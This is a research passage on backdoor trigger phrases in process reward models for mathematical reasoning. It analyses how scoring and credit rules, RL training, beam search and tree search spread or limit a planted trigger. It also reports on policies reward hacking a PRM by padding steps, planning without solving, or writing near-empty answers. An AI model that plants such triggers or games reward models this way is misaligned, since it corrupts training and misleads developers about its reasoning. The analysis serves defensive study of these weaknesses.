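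| One-step effect in step 3 | 0.3 | 0.096 | 0.698 | 0.3 |
| One-step effect in step 5 | 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.678 | 0.99 |
| Carry-over from step 3 | 0.9 | 0.786 | 0.954 | 0.99 |
| Sound solution | 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

(The sum is five times the mean in every row.)

The trigger has almost no effect in step 2, which already had a good score. In step 3 it hides the error itself, but the minimum rises only to 0.3 because step 5 now has the lowest score. The product grows almost fivefold but is still only about a sixth of the sound solution's. The mean rises the most, by 0.158, but also stays below the sound solution's.

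Under the last-score rule, only the final step's score counts. Inflating just one of the first four steps leaves the total at 0.3, while inflating step 5 raises it to 0.99, above the sound solution, even though the error in step 3 still scores low. Accidental weaknesses can also affect the end of a solution. Snell and colleagues, who used the last score, found that search sometimes produced solutions ending in repetitive steps with little information, which they attributed to exploitation of the PRM.

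With carry-over, the flawed solution ties with the sound one under the minimum and beats it under the other three rules. Inflating one step has less effect under the minimum because some other step still has a low score, but carry-over removes those low scores too. A one-step trigger can have the same effect if the phrase is repeated. If steps 3, 4 and 5 each contain it, the scores are the same as in the carry-over row.

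A product of scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed its smallest factor. So if the trigger changes only one step's score, neither the minimum nor the product can exceed the lowest score among the other steps, which is 0.3 in the example. This protection depends on how well the PRM scores the steps after the error, and some PRMs can only extrapolate there. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on labels only up to the first incorrect step, and Zhang and colleagues deleted all later steps from their training data to avoid confusing the model.

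Suppose steps 4 and 5 follow sensibly from the mistake, and the PRM gives each of them 0.85 instead of 0.4 and 0.3. Without a trigger, the minimum is still 0.2. With a one-step effect in step 3, the minimum rises to 0.85, close to the sound solution's, and the product rises from 0.117 to 0.579. In this case a one-step effect does almost as much damage as carry-over. A PRM trained with the labelling scheme in *AutoPRM*, which marks every step after the first error as incorrect, should be less exposed because it is trained to score those steps low.

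Some PRMs also often give their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and two versions of EurusPRM did this in more than 40% of solutions written by a Qwen model. For those solutions, the minimum and last-score rules give the same score. A trigger in the final step would then raise the minimum as far as the next-lowest score, which might be quite high.

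If a solution's score is the mean of its step scores, the effect of one inflated step shrinks in proportion to the number of steps. Yu and colleagues rejected one candidate for their scorer because the reasoning they wanted to score often exceeded its limit of 512 steps. At that length, raising one step's score from 0.2 to 0.99 adds only 0.0015 to the mean, but it multiplies the product by almost five, as it would at any length.

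*Grounding the Score* also tried rules that first classify each step as right or wrong. Its streak score adds the length of the current run of correct steps at each correct step and subtracts 1 at each incorrect one. In a nine-step solution where only the fifth step is wrong, the two runs of four correct steps add 10 each and the wrong step subtracts 1, for a total of 19 before rescaling. If a trigger makes the fifth step count as correct, the runs join and the total rises to 45. If the only wrong step were the first, the same trigger would raise the total only from 35 to 45.

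### Adding steps to a solution

A trigger can also arrive in a step that was not there before. A policy might restate its progress, which introduces no error, and include the phrase. Shihab and colleagues worked out when extra steps raise a mean. Take a solution of k steps with average score r̄, and insert m steps with average score a. The scores now add up to kr̄ + ma over k + m steps, so

new mean = (kr̄ + ma)/(k + m)

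and subtracting the old mean gives

change = m/(k + m) × (a − r̄).

The fraction is always positive, so padding raises the mean exactly when the inserted steps score higher on average than the original ones, and lowers it when they score lower.

In the five-step example, the original average is 0.54. Adding one step with a trigger and a score of 0.99 raises it to 0.615, and adding twenty such steps raises it to 0.9, the same as the sound solution's average without padding. Padding raises the scores of bad solutions more than those of good ones, because a − r̄ in the formula is larger for bad solutions. If both solutions in the example gained twenty steps at 0.99, the gap between their averages would shrink from 0.36 to 0.072.

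Adding steps affects other rules differently. If the original scores stay the same, extra steps can't raise the minimum or the product, since each one multiplies the product by at most 1. The last score changes only if the new step comes at the end. A sum rises with every step that has a positive score, however poor. The geometric mean, like the ordinary mean, rises when the added steps score above it, and twenty steps at 0.99 would take it from 0.455 to 0.847. It corrects the product's bias against long solutions but loses the product's resistance to padding.

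Shihab and colleagues found that padding often raised the Qwen model's score, but they averaged its step scores. The model's developers multiply them instead, and under that rule padding could raise the total only by raising the scores of the original steps.

An inserted step can also change the scores of later steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. The proof holds the original scores fixed, but a PRM scores every later step with the inserted text in its prefix. The formula is exact only if the new steps come at the end or the later scores don't change. A carry-over trigger would change them a lot. In the example, inserting one step with this trigger just before the error would give the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. The mean would be 0.96 instead of 0.615, and the minimum would rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Inserted steps that affect only their own scores could not raise the minimum,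 however many were added.

### A search for text that raises the score

The token search by Tiwari and colleagues, which used unpoisoned PRMs, is the closest experimental evidence on how aggregation rules interact with inserted text.

The search started with eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems and a string of 1, 50 or 100 empty positions. For each position, the program kept a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It shifted these probabilities to raise the average score, using the PRM's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the score. A penalty that grew over 1,000 rounds pushed each position towards a single token. The team then attached the finished string to eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which the search had not used. With 100 tokens, the average scores were as follows:

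| PRM and rule | Search problems, no string | Search problems, with string | New problems, no string | New problems, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters, last score | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters, last score | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters, minimum | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

Only the smallest model was vulnerable, and only to a long string. Its average on new problems reached 0.335 with a single token and 0.529 with 50 tokens.

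The jump to 0.924 also depends on the rule for combining step scores. The string came at the end of the solution, so it could change only the last score. If it were part of the last step of a ten-step solution, the same jump of 0.619 would raise the mean, which is Skywork's own rule, by about 0.06.

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that taking the minimum step score protected the Qwen model because raising one step's score pushed others down. Taking the minimum can limit the effect of raising a single low score, since the minimum rises only as far as the next-lowest score. But they report no step scores showing that the others fell, and several of their own results make the explanation doubtful.

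The larger Skywork model also resisted, even though its solution score is the last score rather than the minimum. The string was placed where it should raise the last score most, yet the average on new problems rose by less than 0.06. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this resistance to the model's size. Size might also explain the Qwen result, since that model is about equally large. The two families also differ in their training objective and in where the string was placed, and the experiment never compared scoring rules on the same model.

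The Qwen search also did badly on the problems it was run on. The average score was 0.658 without any string, and the best averages the search found with 1, 50 and 100 tokens were 0.355, 0.354 and 0.437. A search that worked well should have found a string that did little harm, unless any text between the question and the solution lowers the scores. In either case, a score-raising string could still exist. Using the minimum step score as the solution's score may have made the search harder, because at any moment the gradient comes only from the lowest-scoring step in each solution. An attacker who alters training labels wouldn't face this difficulty, because they don't need to search for a string.

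Reinforcement learning against the Qwen model easily exploited the minimum rule once the policy wrote only a single empty sentence, because the minimum for a one-step solution is that step's score. More generally, if the other scores stay the same, removing a low-scoring step can raise the minimum and never lowers it. The rule therefore protects against padding but not against a policy that omits steps where it might make a mistake.

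With eight problems in each set, the smaller differences in the table mean little. The Qwen model's average without any string was 0.658 on one set of flawed solutions and 0.287 on the other, a gap almost nine times the 0.042 drop that the string caused on new problems. The rise for the small Skywork model is large enough to take seriously. The results for the two larger models are compatible with a small rise, a small fall or no effect. Repeating the search on the Qwen model with the last score, and on the small Skywork model with the minimum, would be an easy way to separate the effect of the rule from that of the model.

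These results don't show how a poisoned copy of these PRMs would behave. A PRM could still contain a planted phrase even if the search fails on it. Finding text that inflates a PRM's scores also does not prove that someone planted it, since the small Skywork model gave near-perfect scores to flawed solutions although nobody is known to have tampered with it.

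## How reinforcement learning spreads the trigger into the policy

An aggregation rule scores a solution that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the scores also influence which solutions the policy writes next, so a phrase that earns extra reward can become more common. This happens only if the policy sometimes writes the phrase and the training algorithm assigns some of the extra reward to the text that contains it.

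### Whether the policy ever writes the phrase

If a phrase occurs in a fraction p of the policy's solutions, the chance of seeing it at least once in N solutions is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The runs in *Stop Summation* give realistic values for N. Each update used 512 solutions, eight for each of 64 problems, and training on Qwen's mathematics models lasted 500 updates.

| Solutions that contain the phrase | Chance of seeing it in one update | Chance of seeing it in 500 updates | Expected appearances in 500 updates |
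|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | almost 100% | 2,560 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | almost 100% | 256 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 92% | 2.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 23% | 0.26 |

Some developers sample far more solutions. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used 8,192 solutions per update for small policies and 32,768 for policies with 7 billion parameters. Over 500 updates at the larger size, a phrase that appears in one of every million solutions would turn up about 16 times.

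An ordinary phrase is much more likely to appear by chance than a rare string, because a language model writes one token at a time and the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the first word of a five-word phrase has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing at a given point in a solution, and each later word has a 1 in 2 chance given the words before it. The whole phrase then has a probability of 1 in 1,600 at that point. A string of five unrelated tokens, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, has a probability of 10⁻²⁵, which is too low for any feasible amount of sampling to produce it by accident.

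Rare strings may also be harder to plant. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which studies backdoors in agents, found that triggers made of random characters needed more poisoned data than natural-sounding ones. In a PRM's training data, though, an ordinary phrase will also occur in unpoisoned steps with honest "incorrect" labels, which teach the PRM that a step can contain the phrase and still be wrong.

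An attacker could make even a rare phrase common in the policy's output by adding it to the policy's training text. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually fine-tune the policy on written solutions, which it learns to imitate. If 1% of those solutions contained the phrase, the policy would probably write it in roughly 1% of its own, and the first row of the table would apply. The attacker would need influence over the policy's training data as well as the PRM's, although one compromised source of solutions could supply both. A prompt template or worked example that contains the phrase might have a similar effect.

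Reinforcement learning does not necessarily remove a backdoor introduced by fine-tuning. *Malice in Agentland* fine-tuned a customer-service agent on data with 5% poisoned examples, and the agent misbehaved in 99.7% of tests with the trigger. Further training with GRPO on 200 clean tasks, rewarding only task completion, raised the agent's success rate from 35.4% to 44.6%, but the agent still misbehaved in 99.7% of the trigger tests. The trigger was in the agent's input and never appeared during the clean training, so the reward could not discourage the bad behaviour. A phrase seeded into the policy's own reasoning would appear during training, and a poisoned PRM would reward it.

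### From a few appearances to a habit

If one of the eight solutions in a GRPO group contains the phrase and the other seven all have the same reward, the solution with the phrase gets an advantage of about 2.5, whether the phrase added 0.79 or 0.01 to its reward. This is because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the gap. Real solutions also differ in many other ways that affect their rewards, so a gain of 0.01 would usually have little effect on the advantage, while a gain of 0.79 would often raise it noticeably.

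If GRPO gives the whole solution one reward, the update makes everything in a successful solution more likely, including its algebra and its typos. The policy learns to favour the trigger phrase itself only if, over many appearances, solutions with it earn higher rewards on average than solutions without it. A handful of appearances in a whole run is therefore unlikely to be enough.

The trigger phrase "Wait, that doesn't look right" mostly appears in solutions that have already gone wrong, and these may have below-average rewards even with an inflated step. In the five-step example used for the aggregation rules, the flawed solution's scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 2.7. A trigger that raises step 3 to 0.99 brings the sum to 3.49, still below the 4.5 of a sound solution with 0.9 on every step. In a group of mostly sound solutions, the update would therefore make the phrase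 less likely.

If the phrase does pay on average, its growth should accelerate. In the simplest model, the policy makes one choice per solution, to write the phrase or not, and training adjusts the log-odds of that choice. If the phrase adds Δ to the expected reward, the average push on the log-odds is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × Δ

While p is small, the push is proportional to p, so a phrase that starts at 1 in 1,000 takes about ten times as long to become common as one that starts at 1 in 100. This factor is only rough because practical training algorithms rescale their updates. As the phrase spreads, the policy produces more examples for the update to reinforce. Once nearly every solution contains the phrase, 1 − p approaches zero and so does the push, but nothing in the PRM's scores removes the phrase.

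This growth can be fast. In one *Stop Summation* run that also used known answers, solutions marked correct first contained repetitive text at update 361, and training had collapsed by update 365.

### Summed and minimum credit

A credit rule decides how much reward each step receives for what follows it. The amount is the step's return. Under the standard rule, without discounting, it is the step's own score plus the scores of all later steps:

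Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

When the trigger inflates only the score of step 3, the returns of steps 1, 2 and 3 each rise by 0.79. The returns of steps 4 and 5 don't change, because those steps come after the inflated score. The update therefore reinforces both the trigger phrase and the text that led up to it.

PURE, the method proposed in *Stop Summation*, replaces the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one has that lowest score as its return, and later steps have a return of zero. In the example, the returns of steps 1 to 3 rise only from 0.2 to 0.3, because step 5 becomes the lowest-scoring step. The returns of steps 4 and 5 rise from 0 to 0.3, which is a side effect of using scores between 0 and 1. PURE's own PRM gives wrong steps negative scores, which makes a return of zero neutral, so the trigger would move some of the penalty from steps 1 to 3 to steps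 4 and 5.

In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation. It multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, then sums the results as usual. With the setting from the main experiments, the return of step 1 in the example rises from 0.24 to 0.33, close to the result of the exact rule.

Many GRPO pipelines give the whole solution one reward, so the aggregation rule determines how much a trigger raises that reward, and every step shares the gain.

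### Rewarding the change in score

A pipeline can also reward each step for how much it changes the PRM's score. The theory behind this comes from Ng, Harada and Russell, who studied in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) when extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They considered a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. For a reasoning model, the state is the prefix. Write xᵢ for the prefix after step i and γ for the discount, a factor of at most 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The extra reward for step i is

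Fᵢ = γΦ(xᵢ) − Φ(xᵢ₋₁)

The step gains the potential of the new prefix and loses that of the old one. Without discounting (γ = 1), the extra rewards over a whole solution add up to

[Φ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + [Φ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + … + [Φ(xₙ) − Φ(xₙ₋₁)] = Φ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The starting potential Φ(x₀) depends only on the question, so it is the same for every solution. If the final potential Φ(xₙ) is also fixed, for example at zero, the extra rewards add the same amount to every solution and can't change which policy is best.

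*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that when a task ends after a limited number of steps, the total reward still includes the potential of the last state, which depends on what the policy did. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition normally subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but no transition follows the last step. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the leftover term is harmless if the policy's actions can't affect it, and the standard way to ensure this is to set the final potential to zero.

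For a PRM, the potential of each prefix is its PRM score. Without a trigger, step 3 of the example has a reward of 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, and step 4 has 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. With a trigger whose effect lasts one step, the rewards are 0.99 − 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.4 − 0.99 = −0.59. Step 3 gains 0.79 and step 4 loses 0.79, so the return of step 3, which includes the reward of step 4, stays the same. Step 4 has a lower return regardless of its content, which adds noise to training but on average doesn't favour any continuation.

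A carry-over effect does not cancel in this way. The final score rises from 0.3 to 0.99 and no later step reverses the increase, so the return of step 3 rises by 0.69. A one-step trigger in the final step has the same effect. Fixing the final potential at zero removes both gains, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential had built up.

This protection requires another reward, such as an outcome check, to define success. With the final potential at zero, the PRM contributes the same amount to every complete solution, so a policy trained on the PRM alone has nothing to learn. The theorem also describes only the best policy, not how training reaches it, so a poisoned PRM could still slow learning or add noise. A pipeline can also break the cancellation if it rescales individual step rewards before adding them up, or if it credits each step only with its own reward, since step 3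 then keeps its 0.79.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards of this form but keeps the final potential. Its PRM estimates h, the probability that a step makes the solution unrecoverable given that all earlier steps were sound. The potential is the logarithm of the product of the values 1 − h so far, so the reward for a step is log(1 − h). Suppose a trigger in step 3 lowers h from 0.8 to 0.01. The step's reward rises from −1.61 to −0.01. The gain remains even if the PRM's estimates of h for steps 4 and 5 don't change, because every later product includes the inflated factor. An assessor therefore has to check whether the potential falls back after the trigger, which depends on how the pipeline computes it from the PRM's output.

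### Clipped and differenced rewards

Gao and colleagues tested two other changes to PRM rewards, meant to stop policies from padding their solutions. They trained the policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second network to estimate a baseline. The reward combined the PRM's scores, weighted by 1, with a reward for a correct final answer, weighted by 5.

The untrained policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 24.9% of the problems in the MATH test set. Training on the answer reward alone raised this to 30.6%. When the plain PRM scores were added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data. The policy learned to add short, empty steps, some only a single word or an emoji. One solution ended in steps such as "Step ready.", which scored only 0.12, yet the solution's summed return was 146.42. A trigger phrase that raised each empty step's score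 to 0.99 would make the reward for padding about eight times as large.

The first change, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero. No step can then earn a positive reward, so padding does not increase the total reward. A trigger can still cancel a penalty. With a threshold of 0.5, the trigger raises the reward for step 3 of the example from −0.3 to 0.

The second change, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The exceptions are the second-to-last step, which keeps its full score, and the last step, which gets no PRM reward. The rewards from any step before the last to the end of the solution add up to that step's own score, so the total for a solution equals the score of its first step, however long the solution is.

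Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite direction. Shaping subtracts the inflated score from the reward of the step after the trigger phrase, which counts toward the triggered step's return. Delta subtracts it from the reward of the step before, which is not part of that return, so the triggered step keeps the entire gain even if the trigger inflates only one step's score.

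The table shows the return of step 3, which contains the trigger, under each rule. These returns exclude any reward for the final answer.

| Credit rule | No trigger | One-step effect | Carry-over effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 0.9 | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| Exact minimum | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Change in score, final potential kept | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.09 |
| Change in score, final potential zero | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
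| Clip with threshold 0.5, summed | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The zero in the minimum row comes from the cut-off after the worst step. With carry-over, steps 1 and 2 have the lowest scores, at 0.9, so step 3 comes after the cut-off and gets no credit. PURE's smooth version has no sharp cut-off, and the return of step 3 rises from 0.24 to 0.38 under that version. If the phrase were in step 1, the exact rule would credit it too.

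Both changes worked against padding. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, about the same as with the answer reward alone or slightly better. Standardising the PRM scores, an older remedy, only delayed the failure. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five. Gao and colleagues did not test a phrase that inflates the score of an existing step. Judging from the arithmetic, Clip would probably limit the gain in that case, but Delta would not.

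### What a drift penalty can hold back

Developers often add a penalty when the policy's text becomes much more likely than it was under a reference model, usually the model that training started from. If β is the strength of this penalty and the phrase adds Δ to a solution's reward, the best policy under the combined objective has

new odds of the phrase = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

This assumes that solutions with and without the phrase are otherwise alike. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.1. At that value, a gain of 0.79 multiplies the phrase's odds by about 2,700. A phrase that starts in 1 in 1,000 solutions would end up in 73% of them, while one that starts in 1 in a million would reach only 0.3%. If the credit rule cuts the gain to 0.1, the odds are multiplied by only 2.7.

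*Stop Summation* uses a much weaker penalty, with β at 0.001. At that setting, even a gain of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the phrase by e¹⁰⁰, so the penalty does not limit the phrase in practice. Training may stop long before the policy reaches these end points. When credit is summed, the policy can also raise Δ by repeating the phrase in more steps, so the penalty is a weaker safeguard than the single-step figures suggest.

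### Training with summed and minimum credit

*Stop Summation* compares the two credit rules on an unpoisoned PRM. The PRM, trained on PRM800K, provided the only reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems. Under summed credit, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. Under minimum credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and the best saved version averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on known answers alone.

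Minimum credit delayed exploitation of the PRM but did not prevent it. At update 270, the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Something similar happened in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

By update 25 the policy had written 12,800 solutions, so a planted trigger that appears in one in a million solutions would have had about a 1% chance of occurring by then, and about a 13% chance by update 270. In a pipeline like this, accidental weaknesses would probably ruin the run before the policy found such a rare trigger. A trigger that appears in 1 in 1,000 solutions would have occurred about 13 times by update 25 and 138 times by update 270.

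*Stop Summation* describes three ways in which policies exploited the PRM:

- **Planning without solving.** In one training example, the solution opened with three steps of planning, which scored well, followed by six steps of working that contained errors. Summed credit made the planning more likely and the wrong working less likely, so the policy learned to plan and stop there. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, a trained policy wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use and never calculated anything. Minimum credit made every step of the training example less likely, with the largest reduction at the first error.
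- **Writing everything as one step.** The cause was the baseline that penalised solutions with more steps. The policy stopped using blank lines, and the PRM then saw the whole solution as a single step. If such a policy also wrote a trigger phrase, one inflated score would cover all of its reasoning.
- **Writing almost nothing.** The policy answered mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response. The PRM can't tell that no solution will follow. This was the most common failure when the PRM was the only reward, even under minimum credit.

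The first failure most closely resembles what a one-step trigger would do under summed credit. Steps with a certain feature earned high scores, the credit rule summed them, and the policy wrote more of those steps. The third failure shows how an arbitrary phrase can take over a policy's output, though "Happy Birthday." probably scored well only because it contains no errors.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues saw a similar divergence with other PRMs. They trained the same Qwen model with an ordinary PRM and with one that learns to rank steps, again without known answers. In both cases the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell, and the policy produced long, highly repetitive text. With their own log-probability reward, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 77.8%, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM. They attribute the improvement to a closer link between step rewards and the final outcome.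 It probably also helped that log(1 − h) is never positive, so extra steps can't increase the total reward. As with Clip, this removes the incentive to pad, but a trigger can still cancel the penalty for a bad step.

### Style and content in a trained policy

Tiwari and colleagues gave each solution a single PRM score, so their runs avoid the summed-credit problem. The policies still earned rewards above 0.8 while solving almost no problems. Under the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates as the policy settled on one stock opening sentence.

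The team then investigated what the smaller Skywork PRM was rewarding. They took the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, and reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics. If the policy had learned to reason better, the rewording should not have lowered the scores.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
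| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the average score by 0.395, and rewording took away 0.169, or 43% of the gain. Rewording usually has a smaller effect. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, it lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average. The trained policy had therefore probably found particular wordings that the PRM favoured. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can move a policy towards wording the PRM rewards without anyone specifying that wording, which is one part of the mechanism.

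The other 57% of the gain is harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues call it the content component, but accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so better reasoning is unlikely to explain much of it. The policy may have learned to write longer or more elaborate arguments whose structure survived the rewording, so more than 43% of the gain could have come from exploiting the PRM. A planted trigger that depended on exact words would mostly count as style in this test, since rewording would tend to remove it.

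### From accidental flaws to a planted trigger

In all of these runs, policies adopted features that raised their PRM scores without improving the answer. The runs don't show that a policy would adopt a planted phrase, because the features the policies exploited, such as planning and repetition, were probably common in their output from the start.

The accidental flaws also interfered with the task. A policy that writes only a greeting can't solve anything, and one that fills its output with repeated steps may never reach an answer. Developers who track accuracy would notice within a few dozen updates. A trigger phrase takes a few words and leaves room for a full solution, so a policy could adopt it without losing accuracy, at least at first.

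The damage might come later, when the policy loses useful feedback. If the policy learns to put the phrase in every step, and every step then scores about 0.99, the PRM can no longer separate sound steps from flawed ones. If all eight solutions in a GRPO group have exactly the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. If their rewards differ slightly, say between 0.985 and 0.99, dividing by the standard deviation turns those differences into advantages of normal size. The policy would then keep changing in response to differences that have little to do with its reasoning, while the reward curve stayed nearly perfect.

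## How the trigger steers best-of-N, beam search and tree search

Search uses the PRM's scores without changing the policy, so a trigger phrase selected in one query is no more likely to appear in the next. Within a query, though, the phrase can determine which text the policy continues from. The damage depends largely on how early the search discards the alternatives.

### A beam search that meets a rare phrase

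Best-of-N selection ranks only finished solutions, whereas beam search selects among partial ones. In each round, the policy writes several possible next steps for each prefix in the beam (the current set of partial solutions), and the search keeps only the extended prefixes that the PRM scores highest. If it keeps only one, the search is greedy. The ranking can use the latest step's score alone or the accumulated scores of all steps so far. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested both.

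Suppose a search scores 16 candidates per round, keeps four, and has the policy write four continuations of each. It runs for ten rounds, and each new step has a 0.001 chance of containing the trigger phrase. The PRM then scores 160 steps, and the phrase appears somewhere in

1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰ ≈ 15%

of searches. The layout is realistic. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, kept four prefixes with four continuations each in their smaller searches. They allowed up to 30 steps, which would raise the figure to 38%.

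Now suppose the search ranks prefixes by their latest score, and ordinary prefixes in the beam score about 0.8. In round 3, the phrase appears in a flawed step and raises its score to 0.99, so that prefix ranks first. If the trigger's effect carries over to later steps, the prefix's four continuations in round 4 also score 0.99, because the phrase is still in their prefix. The twelve continuations of the other three prefixes score about 0.8, so the four triggered continuations fill the beam. From then on, every candidate contains the phrase and scores 0.99, so the PRM can't rank them and the search becomes unguided sampling from one flawed prefix. This requires one more round after the phrase appears, so it happens in about 13% of searches.

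A takeover doesn't always produce a wrong answer. If the phrase appears in a sound step, the search continues from correct reasoning, though without guidance. Suppose the policy alone solves 60% of problems and search raises that to 80%. If accuracy fell back to 60% on all the searches the phrase takes over, overall accuracy would drop to about 77%. The drop would be larger if the phrase tended to appear alongside mistakes.

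A trigger with a one-step effect doesn't change the scores of the continuations in round 4. If the PRM gives them 0.3 because of the error in step 3, they rank below the others and the search drops the branch. The triggered branch has then taken up one place in the beam for one round, and four of the next 16 candidates. The trigger would fill the whole beam only if the phrase appeared in at least four of the 16 candidates in the same round, which has a probability of about two in a billion. A greedy search lacks this protection because it keeps only the triggered prefix.

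The effect of a one-step trigger can last longer if the PRM scores later steps leniently once an error has passed, or if the search ranks prefixes by accumulated scores, because the trigger permanently replaces the flawed step's low score. For example, a flawed prefix that would have scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 without the trigger would average 0.6 after four steps. If the trigger raises the third score to 1.0, the average is 0.8, level with the prefix's competitors.

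### What remains for a vote

Best-of-16 with ten-step solutions also scores 160 steps, so the phrase is just as likely to appear. The triggered solution may win, depending on the aggregation rule, but the other 15 solutions remain, unaffected by the phrase. In a majority vote, the triggered solution gets one of 16 votes.

Even a vote weighted by PRM scores is fairly resistant to the trigger. In *AIRL-S*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add up the scores of solutions that share an answer, as Khalifa and colleagues did, and score each solution by its lowest-scoring step. If six solutions reach the right answer and score 0.7 each, that answer totals 4.2, while one triggered solution adds less than 1 to the total for its own answer.

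After a takeover in beam search, all four finished solutions extend the triggered prefix. If that prefix contains the error, all four will probably repeat it, leaving no other answers to vote for.

Running several separate searches restores some independence. *KARL* (2026), a report on agents that answer questions by searching documents, does this with a value model, which estimates the chance of success from a partial attempt. Weighting the votes by the model's scores beat plain majority voting, while returning only the top-scored answer did worse than plain voting. In five separate beam searches like the one above, the trigger phrase would appear in three or more only about 2.6% of the time, so a plain majority vote across the five would usually withstand it, though it would take five times the compute.

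Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) gets a similar separation inside one search by splitting the beam into subtrees that don't compete. A triggered prefix can win its own subtree but can't displace prefixes in the others. Search within each subtree is greedy, so even a one-step trigger could determine its result. The separation need not reduce accuracy. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, DVTS beat best-of-N by 2.8% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and by 1.5% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With larger models, the gains from the PRM were weaker and majority voting was hard to beat.

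### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps the branches it has already explored and can return to them. Cinquin and colleagues describe four phases, which the search repeats until its budget runs out:

1. **Select.** Starting from the question, follow promising steps down the tree to a prefix that the search has not yet extended.
2. **Expand.** Have the policy write new steps from that prefix.
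3. **Roll out.** Let the policy continue from a new step to a finished solution.
4. **Back up.** Add the resulting value to the record of every prefix on the path back to the question.

For the first phase, Jin and colleagues use a rule called UCT (Upper Confidence Bound for Trees). In its standard form, it picks the next step with the highest value of

W/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of visits to that step, W is the total value those visits returned, N is the number of visits to the prefix before it, and c is a constant. The first term is the step's average value so far. The second is large for steps with few visits, so the search keeps trying them occasionally.

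In one example, the tree search skips the rollout and backs up the PRM's score of each newly added step. It chooses between a flawed step A, which contains the trigger phrase, and a sound step B, whose visits always return 0.8. If the trigger affects only the score of the step that contains it, the first visit to A returns 0.99, but later visits reach steps beyond it, which score 0.3. After two visits, A's average is 0.645, already below B's. If B were a mediocre step that returned 0.4, A's average would take seven visits to fall below B's.

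The inflated score also enters the average of every prefix before A. If A would have scored 0.2 without the trigger, the average of a prefix with ten visits is 0.079 too high. This excess shrinks with more visits, but only if the search returns to those prefixes. A search with few visits per step may end before that happens, and one that returns the highest-scoring solution it found makes that choice without using the averages.

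If the trigger's effect carries over to later steps, every visit below A returns 0.99, so further visits reinforce the error instead of correcting it. If c is 0.5 and the search divides 100 visits between A and B, the formula gives B only about 12. Without the trigger, A would return 0.3 and B would get about 97. Even with the trigger, B stays in the tree, whereas a beam search would have removed it.

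The trigger's effect depends as much on which value the search backs up as on the formula. In the version that Cinquin and colleagues tested, the search completes each rollout and backs up only the PRM's score of the finished solution. The inflated score from a one-step trigger in the middle of a solution therefore never enters the averages, but carry-over still affects them because it raises the score of every finished solution that contains the phrase.

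### Searches that choose by chance

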